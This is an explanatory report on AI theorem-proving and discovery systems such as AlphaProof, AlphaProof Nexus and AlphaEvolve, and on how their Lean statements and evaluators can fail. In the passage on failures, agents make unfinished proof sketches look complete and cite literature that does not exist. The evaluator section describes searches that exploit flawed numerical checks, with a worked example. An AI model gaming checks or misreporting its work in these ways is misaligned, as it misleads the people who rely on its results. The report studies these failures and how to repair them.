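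DeepMind used autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean, to produce training problems for AlphaProof. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and DeepMind trained a Gemini model on these and on further, automatically generated examples. The model then turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, or roughly 80 versions of each problem. Its translations were correct 60% of the time on a test of 50 Olympiad problems. A wrong translation can still be useful for training, because it is usually a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

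During training, a program called the matchmaker assigns statements to AlphaProof and randomly chooses whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The matchmaker gives high priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Statements that remain unsolved after several attempts get a tenth of that priority, and those that AlphaProof proves every time get a thousandth. Each statement starts with a budget of 250 search rounds, which grows with each recent failure up to 16,000.

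AlphaProof learns from its own attempts only when they end in a proof or a disproof, and one in ten of its training examples comes from Mathlib. The translation work took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Training took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The trained network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search rounds each, which earlier versions could not do even with far longer searches.

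### Training on a single problem

A hard problem may stay unsolved however long the search runs, and AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts. Test-time reinforcement learning addresses this by generating variants of the problem, some of which the system can solve and learn from.

Gemini writes the variants after seeing 791 examples of how to vary a problem. It might simplify or generalise the statement, or propose a smaller result that could help with the proof. The system then generates more variants from the promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of the proof network trains on these and on the original problem until it solves the original or runs out of computing time.

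The table shows how much results improve with more computing on two sets of problems that people translated into Lean. One set has 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding pure geometry, and the other has 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
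| Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first, which roughly doubles the Putnam result and adds 25 percentage points to the Olympiad result. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad's number theory problems and 73% of its algebra problems, but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

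### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem from the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. The geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions by the contest's rules and gave each full marks, which left the two systems one point short of a gold medal.

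According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), students competing in the Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof spent two to three days of test-time learning on each problem it solved, while AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds once it had a formal version of its problem.

People also translated the problems into Lean. Gowers and Myers had advised that what mattered most was whether the system could solve a formally stated problem, and students likewise receive the paper in their own language. Translation can be difficult, though. Experts failed to formalise one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

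Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested 500 possible answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the hardest problem. The full proof attempts then focused on the answers it had not disproved.

### AlphaProof Nexus

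An Olympiad problem has a known solution that uses standard tools. Research problems may need a longer argument, which is hard to find by choosing tactics one at a time. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system in which a general language model plans the argument and Lean checks it.

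The user provides a Lean file with the theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should be. Markers show which parts the system may edit, much as in AlphaEvolve. A file like this, which compiles but may still have gaps, is a proof sketch. The system must fill every gap without changing the theorem.

The simplest version, the basic agent, has several subagents that work independently. Each runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop. The model reasons about the problem and edits the sketch, then Lean compiles it and returns any error messages, and the model tries again. If gaps remain at the end of an episode, the subagent adds a note about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from there.

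In the full agent, subagents can also send any gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The system inserts a proof directly into the sketch. A disproof can be just as helpful, because it shows the subagent that it is trying to prove something false.

The other addition is an evolutionary search over sketches. An unfinished proof has no obvious score, which is the problem that kept FunSearch from being applied to theorem proving. AlphaProof Nexus uses a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and tends to pick highly rated sketches for further work. The ratings are a language model's judgments and may be wrong. They affect which sketches the system works on, but Lean still determines whether a proof is complete.

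One problem the agent solved shows how the parts work together. Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let *B* be the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of one member of each set have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to *N* stays above some fixed positive level once *N* is large.

The answer is no, essentially because some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121 and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85, so sums of members below these powers reach at most 206. The next sum is 243, which leaves a gap from 207 to 242. The agent's proof uses close pairs of powers repeatedly to thin out the set of sums and show that its lower density is zero.

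In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate, a subagent guessed the answer, wrote a proof sketch and sent its four unproved steps to AlphaProof, which proved three in about ten minutes. The subagent concluded that the fourth was too big and broke it into smaller steps about nearby powers and the gaps they cause. After more edits, it called AlphaProof again, which proved all the remaining steps in under three minutes.

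### What AlphaProof Nexus solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated some of them into Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 available translations, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per problem. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, and experts on the team confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Another two were variants of the listed problems, one of them more general than Erdős's original question.

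The team also ran the agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their properties. It proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproven.

A solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in model use, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. These figures leave out spending on the 344 problems the agent failed to solve, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the solvable ones was a significant expense.

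The system can search for a construction and a proof of its quality at the same time. On a problem in optimisation, the researchers let the agent change both the step sizes of a known algorithm and the proof that it converges. The agent found new step sizes and proved a better guarantee for them, that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps. The system also settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

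When the agent failed, its best sketches often looked more complete than they were. Many put the whole difficulty into a single gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and telling the model not to do this did not stop it. Others left a gap with a note that the missing result was in the literature, when no such result existed. A human reader might have missed either problem in a long written proof, but in Lean each gap is marked with `sorry`.

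### How much the extra machinery adds

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler versions of the agent on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent, which used neither AlphaProof nor evolution, solved all nine. In the six cases they describe in most detail, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on two of the harder problems, including the one about bases 3 and 4, but cost about twice as much on the other four.

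Neither AlphaProof on its own nor basic agents using smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. The language model's strength therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the system. The researchers had chosen the full agent because simple loops did badly on competition problems when they planned the study. They attribute the simple loops' improvement since then to better models and feedback from Lean's compiler.

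The test is biased, however, because it covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so the basic agent could at best match it. Nobody knows whether the basic agent would have solved the same nine if run on all 353 problems, or solved others that the full agent missed.

The later paper *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general language models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. The models worked in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed their remaining budget. They had no internet access and could prove or disprove each conjecture. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9%.

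The simple loop used newer models, so this doesn't show that the loop itself is better. AlphaProof Nexus used a model from February 2026, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out in April and May. Adamczewski also didn't check by hand that the Lean statements matched the conjectures, so a few of the 147 may be easier than the original conjectures. A second checking program confirmed 142 of the 147. It also accepted two proofs that the first program had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, for a total of 144.

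A more direct test of whether added components help used a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 44%. Some models also ran with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, or with a more elaborate loop that could delegate work and keep notes. Neither addition improved the results.

Resolved conjectures cost an average of $6 to $10 each, depending on the model, and the AlphaProof Nexus team estimated roughly $10 for theirs. These averages count only the successes. Adamczewski writes that an attempt usually ends when it reaches the spending limit, so most of Claude Opus 4.8's 345 failures probably cost close to $50. If so, its whole run cost about $130 for every conjecture resolved. A tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

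Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for nearly half, the OEIS entry lists no references or links. In 2013, Sun conjectured that a certain sequence always stays below a bound that depends on the prime numbers. A model disproved this for $56 with a counterexample at *n* = 550,172, which a person would be unlikely to find without a computer.

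Language models have since worked with Lean on a far more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of it that he had developed with Claude. A day later, the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understood the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

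## What people decide and what the systems decide

In all the results described so far, people chose the problems and the test that an answer had to pass. The systems had much more freedom in how they searched for an answer. The table shows who makes each of the main decisions in a research project. When people set the stopping point, they usually do so before the run starts.

| System | Problem | Evaluator | Form of a candidate | Intermediate goals | Stopping point | What is interesting or worth publishing |
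|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | People | People write the scoring program | People: one function inside a fixed skeleton | None, beyond a higher score | People set the computing budget | People |
| AlphaEvolve | People | The user writes it; a language model can add some scores | People mark the code that may change | System: search methods and, optionally, its own prompts | People set the computing budget | People |
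| AlphaProof | People | People choose Lean and approve the statement | People: a series of Lean tactics | System: subgoals and practice variants of the problem | An accepted proof or disproof, or the end of the budget | People |
| AlphaProof Nexus | People, mostly from published lists | Lean, with a statement that people check | People mark the parts of a Lean file that may change | System: lemmas (smaller results) and proof plans | An accepted proof, or a limit such as 3,000 episodes | People; language models rank unfinished sketches |

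### Where the problems come from

Most of AlphaEvolve's first new mathematical results were on problems that two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, had suggested. They also advised Novikov and colleagues on how to turn the problems into inputs for the system.

The Erdős problems given to AlphaProof Nexus came from a public collection of Lean statements described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The collection now holds 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Contributors take the statements from lists that people compiled, such as the catalogue of Erdős's problems, Wikipedia's conjectures and a list by the mathematician Ben Green. AI tools now help write most new entries, but people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each one.

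The systems have had some influence on which questions people ask. The graph reconstruction conjecture says that you can recover any graph (a network of points joined by links) with at least three points from the collection of smaller graphs made by deleting one point at a time. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, experiments with AlphaEvolve helped the researchers formulate two new variants of the conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus then proved one of them. AlphaProof Nexus also proved a conjecture about graphs that a computer program called Graffiti had generated in 1996. Programs produced both that conjecture and its proof, but people decided that it was worth attempting.

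People also decide whether the system has answered the right question. One problem on Green's list is whether two classes of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus settled a version in which the functions take real values, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. The agent could not immediately solve the intended problem. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, the researchers formalized in Lean the question of whether it worked, and the agent proved that it did.

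### "What?" and "How?"

In a diagram of AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues show a human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?". The "What?" consists of the evaluation criteria, a starting program and any background knowledge the user wants to add.

The data centre work shows how much people can fix in advance. When a computing job arrives, Google's cluster management system, Borg, first finds the available machines that can run it. AlphaEvolve evolved only the function that ranks those machines, so a bad function could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. The researchers scored candidates in a simulator based on past workloads and tested the result on recent data that the search had not used. They then chose to deploy it across Google's data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise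 go unused. They preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug a short piece of code.

People also decide some of the "How?". The user chooses whether AlphaEvolve writes out a solution directly, evolves a program that constructs one, or evolves a program that searches for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a constructor suits highly symmetric solutions and evolving a search program suits the rest. In the matrix multiplication work, most of the records came from a simple starting program, but for some matrix sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

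AlphaEvolve takes over more of the "How?" when it evolves its own prompts. Novikov and colleagues thought this might let it do better than it would with human-written prompts. In their test on matrix multiplication, results got worse when they switched prompt evolution off, but this is evidence from only one task. Prompt evolution also leaves the division between user and system intact, because the user's evaluator still determines which programs count as better, whoever wrote the prompt.

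In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a construction, so the system also helps determine the method. An evolved program might combine several rules of thumb with a SAT solver, a standard tool for finding values that satisfy logical conditions. People still choose to use search mode and decide how long each program may run. AlphaEvolve does not choose its own hyperparameters, the settings that control its search, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes letting it do so as a significant step towards greater autonomy.

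AlphaProof's problem variants come closest to goals that a system sets for itself. When AlphaProof trains on a single hard problem, a language model writes far more variants of it than people could vet one by one. But the variants are only practice, and training ends when AlphaProof solves the original problem, even if many variants remain unsolved. Solving a variant is what philosophers call an instrumental goal, one worth reaching only because it helps with another goal. The lemmas that AlphaProof Nexus invents are instrumental in the same way.

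One of AlphaEvolve's tasks could eventually make it harder to keep people's decisions separate from the system's. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up code that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses. The code became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve could change how the code split up the matrices but not the calculation itself. People chose this task and decided to use the result. The gains so far are moderate, and Novikov and colleagues say that each cycle of improvement takes months.

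### How much expert guidance matters

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the 67-problem study, gives the best evidence on how much people contribute after they have set a problem. It reports that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem's subject. Insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. AlphaEvolve got as much as it could out of the advice but kept to its general idea, so a poor suggestion could presumably hold it back. The researchers also got better at writing prompts with practice.

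They report this from their experience across many problems, not from a controlled comparison. An expert may also write a better evaluator, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

An experiment on Nikodym sets isolates the effect of one piece of advice. The setting is a finite version of the plane, with *q* points on each line and *q*² points in total. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that, for every point in the plane, some line through that point has all its other points in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible, or equivalently to leave out as many points as possible. When *q* is the square of a prime number, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set of size

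*q*² − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> + O(*q* log *q*),

where O(*q* log *q*) stands for an error that grows no faster than a constant multiple of *q* log *q*.

When the researchers first gave AlphaEvolve the problem without any hints, it found only sets of size *q*² − O(*q* log *q*). They then repeated the experiment but told the system that the smaller size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets of size *q*² − *cq*<sup>3/2</sup>, for a small constant *c*, and eventually found several constructions that matched the known size.

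The gap between the two results grows with *q*. When *q* = 101² = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points. Ignoring constant factors and smaller terms, the sets from the first run leave out about 94,000 points, while those from the second leave out about 1.03 million, or 11 times as many.

The hint gave the size of a better set but no method for building one. The evaluator already rewarded smaller sets, so the hint seems to have changed what the language model tried. It may have discouraged the model from refining a weaker idea, or the formula may have helped it recall published work. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The researchers could offer this hint only because the answer was already known. On an open problem, a user could tell the system that a better construction exists, but that would be a guess.

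In three dimensions, people did more of the work. AlphaEvolve found a promising Nikodym set based on complicated surfaces, which the proof-writing system Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers simplified the surfaces by hand and added ideas from probability, producing a construction that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. Tao planned to publish the proof in a separate paper.

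Other results in the same study needed less guidance. On the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction close to the best published one without being given the paper, although the underlying model may have seen it in training. The study also reports that AlphaEvolve can work through large classes of problems without extensive expert supervision of each one. Expert guidance therefore seems to improve the results a great deal without always being necessary. The researchers think that combining human expertise with AlphaEvolve's computing power generally gave the best results.

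### Automating what counts as interesting

A system that chose its own research problems would need to tell promising ideas from dull ones. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tried to automate part of this judgement in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory by adding definitions, conjectures and proofs.

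FERMAT has nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures. One of the rules, "exists", turns a relation into a statement that some suitable value exists. For example, it can turn *x* × *z* = *y* into "there is a *z* such that *x* × *z* = *y*", which means that *x* divides *y*. An existing theorem prover, Z3, then tries to prove or disprove the conjectures.

The rules can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and most combinations lead to trivial or dull mathematics. HR, an earlier program of this kind, used measures of interestingness that people had written by hand. The researchers instead evolved the measures with a method called EvoAbstract. Each candidate measure is a short Python program that takes a concept and the theory so far and returns a number, and a fixed procedure uses these numbers to choose what to develop next. As in FunSearch, a language model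 writes new candidates based on the better earlier ones. EvoAbstract also periodically prompts a language model to pick out useful pieces of the best programs and save them in a library for later candidates to use.

To evaluate a measure, EvoAbstract runs the theory-building program with it and checks how many well-known mathematical concepts the program rediscovers. People draw up the list of these concepts beforehand. The score is the expected value of

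Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *R<sub>t</sub>*,

where *R<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if step *t* produces a concept on the list and 0 if it does not. The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, can make later discoveries count for less. The evolved measures found significantly more of the listed concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than the handwritten ones did.

This moves the choice of what to develop next from people to the system, but people still fixed the list, the rules for making definitions and conjectures, the theorem prover and the procedure that turns scores into actions. The list matters most because an evolved measure rates a concept highly if similar concepts tend to lead to mathematics that people already value. If the program invented a valuable concept that nobody had thought of, it would get no credit unless the concept led to something on the list.

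The researchers could run a finished measure in an area of mathematics for which they had no list, and they might find something new. But they would then need another way to judge the results, which at present would probably mean asking mathematicians.

AlphaProof Nexus automates less of this judgement. It ranks proof sketches partly by novelty to guide its search, but people picked the conjectures and checked which results were new.

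### Free means, fixed ends

One could call these systems' work low-agency self-directed research, if "self-directed" refers to the means. The systems can choose which programs to try, which lemmas to prove and which variants to practise on, and in some cases they also write their own prompts or search methods. People can leave these choices to the system because the evaluator checks the final result however the system reached it.

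These systems do not choose their own goals. A doctoral student who finds a problem dull can look for a better one or persuade her supervisor that the question was badly posed. AlphaProof can prove that a statement is false, but it cannot replace it with a more interesting one. Even FERMAT's evolved measures, which come closest to judging what is worth studying, serve a goal that people set.

People can also find value in work that fails the evaluator's test. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that unsuccessful proof attempts in the AlphaProof Nexus project helped their mathematician collaborators understand the problems better. The mathematicians could focus on the marked gaps instead of rechecking the whole argument.

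## When the search finds a flaw in the evaluator

A candidate can also pass the evaluator's test and be worthless. People choose an evaluator *V* because it usually agrees with what they actually want, *U*. For cap sets, *V* and *U* agree exactly because the evaluator checks directly for lines. For many other problems, *V* only approximates *U*, so some candidates have a high *V* and a low *U*. Evaluator exploitation means scoring well through such a flaw instead of solving the intended problem.

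The search has no access to *U*, so a stronger search needs a better evaluator. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, only one of which is good, and the evaluator accepts one in every 1,000 bad candidates. It will accept about ten bad candidates along with the good one, so an accepted candidate has roughly a one in eleven chance of being good. The same evaluator would be adequate for a person who submitted five candidates.

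*U* has a maximum, because no real construction can beat the best possible one, but the score gained from an error in *V* may have no limit. A search that can raise its score either way will eventually run out of real improvements and continue by exploiting the errors.

A search can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without any intention to deceive. Evolutionary programs did this long before anyone combined them with language models, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases. In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking. The creatures instead became tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over. In another, a program that repairs faulty software made a sorting routine return an empty list. The test only checked that the items in the list were in order, so an empty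 list passed. AlphaEvolve's prompt may describe the evaluator, so its language model could in principle aim for a flaw, but selection by score is enough to explain what follows.

### Loopholes in numerical checks

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this behaviour a "cheating phenomenon" and gives examples of its causes. Some evaluators tested a condition at a finite number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Some set-ups relied on cheap language models whose answers were unreliable enough for a candidate to exploit.

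A small example shows how the first kind works. Suppose a problem asks for a function *f* that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at *x* = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The following function passes:

*f*(*x*) = 0.1 − sin²(100π*x*).

At every test point, 100π*x* is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is 0 and *f* is 0.1. Halfway between adjacent test points, for example at *x* = 0.005, the sine is 1 or −1 and *f* is −0.9. The function is negative on about 80% of the interval, yet it passes all 101 tests.

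A finer grid would catch this function, but a similar one could still pass. If the test points are 0.001 apart, replacing 100 with 1,000 in the formula produces a function that passes the check. Random test points work better because a candidate cannot be tailored to them. Ten random points would miss this function less than once in a million attempts. But if a function is negative on only one millionth of the interval, even a million random points would miss it about 37% of the time.

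Integrals have the same weakness, because a computer usually estimates them from a function's values at a finite number of points. The first problem the researchers tried was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large, relative to the square of its total area, for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the overlaps numerically. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly high.

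An exploit is easy to notice when it produces an impossible score. Any score above 0.411 had to be false, but an exploit that scored 0.39 would have looked like a discovery. So the exploits that researchers report are probably the ones that were easiest to notice.

An accurate evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. The study describes searches that drifted towards stable but trivial solutions, which satisfied the evaluator but were of no interest. The researchers had to design evaluators that steered the search away from these solutions.

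Benchmark evaluators can have similar flaws. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses HorizonMath, a set of 101 mainly unsolved problems, some of which ask for an exact formula for a number. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a reference value to many digits. A program that just contains those digits would match too, so HorizonMath also uses a language model to reject such answers, but the language model can make mistakes.

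Hand-written checks can also fail by rejecting correct solutions, which can hide a real discovery but never produces a false one. Another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026 its organisers removed two problems because their programs were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

### Repairing a numerical check

The most thorough repair is to restrict the candidates so that a finite check covers everything. The researchers write that if they tried the overlap problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal pieces. If each piece is 0.01 wide, the overlap changes linearly as the shift moves from one multiple of 0.01 to the next, so its lowest value on that interval is at one of the ends. The evaluator therefore needs to test only the 101 shifts 0, 0.01, 0.02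 and so on up to 1, and the overlap at each shift is a finite sum.

Restricting the search to step functions may exclude the best function. That seems a minor drawback here, because the same restriction worked well on several related problems. On one of them, a step function with 50,000 pieces raised the best known lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961.

When candidates have to be smooth, interval arithmetic can cover the gaps between test points. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds each range outwards, so the true value always lies inside. For the function *f* above, as *x* goes from 0 to 0.01, 100π*x* goes from 0 to π, so the squared sine lies between 0 and 1 and *f* lies between −0.9 and 0.1. The evaluator cannot confirm that *f* is never negative, so it rejects *f*.

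Interval arithmetic also rejects some good candidates. The function *x* − *x*² is never negative between 0 and 1, but if the computer treats its two terms separately, it gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval into shorter pieces narrows the ranges, but the range for the first piece always dips below zero, however short that piece is. From 0 to 0.1, for example, it reaches down to −0.01. Writing the function as *x*(1 − *x*) solves the problem, because neither factor's range includes negative values. The result of the check can therefore depend on how the formula is written.

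Another repair is to turn an approximate answer into an exact one. AlphaEvolve's matrix evaluator did this by rounding, which could miss a method that needs fractions other than halves. For the touching spheres, the evaluator added up how far each pair of spheres overlapped. Computers round their numbers, so this total often can't reach exactly zero. A tiny total doesn't by itself show that an exact arrangement exists, so the researchers looked for totals below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, which were small enough for them to prove that one does.

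Researchers can also check a result with a second method. One problem in the study asks how to arrange thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. The researchers measured the area with a geometry library, and again by testing which points of a dense grid or a random sample fell inside the triangles. Two methods are unlikely to contain the same programming mistake, but they can still miss the same error if both rely on sampling.

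A second method of checking isn't always available. For Kakeya sets in three dimensions, the researchers compared the size formula in Deep Think's proof with the sizes of the actual sets for several primes. In four dimensions the proof gave no exact formula to compare, which was one reason people had to check the proof by hand.

### When the statement is wrong

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a proof cannot pass by being correct only at the test points. In proof search, *V* and *U* differ mostly where the Lean statement differs from the mathematician's question.

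*Formal Conjectures* gives many examples of misformalisation, where a formal statement does not say what its author meant. One entry needed to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 5. The first version of the definition required, in effect:

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

This asks for the coefficient of *every* power of *x* to be odd. But *x*² + 3*x* + 5 also has a coefficient of 0 for *x*³, *x*⁴ and all higher powers, and 0 is even. No polynomial satisfies the definition, so any theorem that begins "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would be true for the empty reason that there aren't any. A prover could settle it in a few lines, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. The corrected version looks only at powers up to the polynomial's degree:

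```lean
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Contributors to the collection have found and fixed 291 misformalisations. Most arose in translation, though a few came from the original mathematical text.

| Where the error arose | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 (87%) | The definition of odd coefficients above |
| A convention that the source left unstated | 23 (8%) | A question meant for all large *N*, written as a question about every *N* |
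| The source text | 16 (5%) | Erdős problem 728, described below |

These are only the errors that somebody noticed. An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and half simpler supporting results, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written. The remaining three were dangerous because they were weaker than the original claims, so a system can get credit for solving an easier problem.

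A prover that attempts every statement in a collection will tend to find the weak ones. If 3% of the 353 Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus attempted were too weak, that would be about ten statements, roughly as many as the nine it solved. The audit covered different statements, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows why the statement behind a kernel-approved proof of an open conjecture needs to be checked again before anyone announces the proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find across the collection, they mostly discover misformalisations.

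An error in the formal statement doesn't always spoil the result. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption, which made the statement weaker. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved it without using the assumption, so the proof also covered the intended problem.

### One question, several meanings

Some statements go wrong because the original question was ambiguous. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved used the word "density" without saying which kind. If the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to a set settles to one value as *N* grows, that value is the set's natural density. If the share swings forever between 20% and 40%, the set has a lower density of 20%, an upper density of 40% and no natural density.

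The agent first found proofs in which "density" meant natural density. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the wording was then changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in part (i) of problem 741, and that the agent also solved the clarified versions.

The answer to problem 741 depends on the kind of density. Part (i) supposes that the sums of pairs of numbers from a set have positive density, and asks whether one can always split the set into two parts whose own sums have positive density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved this for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version is still open.

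Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, and Adamczewski also give a stricter count of what AlphaProof Nexus achieved. Its nine solved statements belong to seven numbered problems, of which it unambiguously resolved four. A fifth, Problem 741, counts as solved under the chosen meaning of density. The other two remain open, because the agent settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other. This doesn't make any of the nine proofs wrong, but "nine Erdős problems" is a generous description.

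Erdős problem 728 was publicly corrected in a similar way. It asks how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! · *b*! divides *n*! · (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Taken literally, the question is trivial. If *a* = *n*, the gap is *b*, and *n*! · *b*! always divides itself, so the gap can be as large as you like. Of its 291 errors, *Formal Conjectures* classes only this one as a mathematical mistake in the source.

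According to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the question, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. Participants in the website's forum agreed to treat it as a partial result and worked out which version should count as the problem.

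The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of it. The new theorem requires *a* and *b* to lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n* for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, which rules out *a* = *n*. For any two positive constants *C*<sub>1</sub> < *C*<sub>2</sub>, it gives infinitely many examples in which the gap lies between *C*<sub>1</sub> log *n* and *C*<sub>2</sub> log *n*. Many people now regard 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI fully resolved on its own, although people had to decide what the question was.

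### Checking that a statement says what it should

One way to test a definition is to prove simple facts about it that ought to be true. In the polynomial example, trying to prove that *x*² + 3*x* + 5 has odd coefficients would have revealed the error, because the attempt would have failed. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind. Similarly, before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture about an integer sequence, it had to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. This check can catch a wrong definition, but not one that is wrong only for later terms, or a mistake in the conjecture itself.

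Another method is to let a prover attempt both the statement and its negation. A quick disproof of a conjecture that experts believe suggests that the formal statement is missing a condition, and a quick proof of a famous problem is just as suspicious. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* run AlphaProof on new submissions partly for this reason. But the method catches only errors that make a statement easy to settle, so it misses a flawed statement that is as hard as the intended one.

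In the end, somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement. Expert reviewers do this for every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, and errors still get through. Review is also slower than translation by language models. Provers can help by narrowing down what to read. An expert who checks only the statements that a system claims to have solved might have 44 to read instead of 492.

Corrections can also be slow to take effect. *Formal Conjectures* releases frozen versions so that people can compare AI systems on identical problems, and it corrects mistakes only in the next version. The four unprovable statements in the audited set of 100 therefore limit every system to a score of 96%.

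### What else has to be right in Lean

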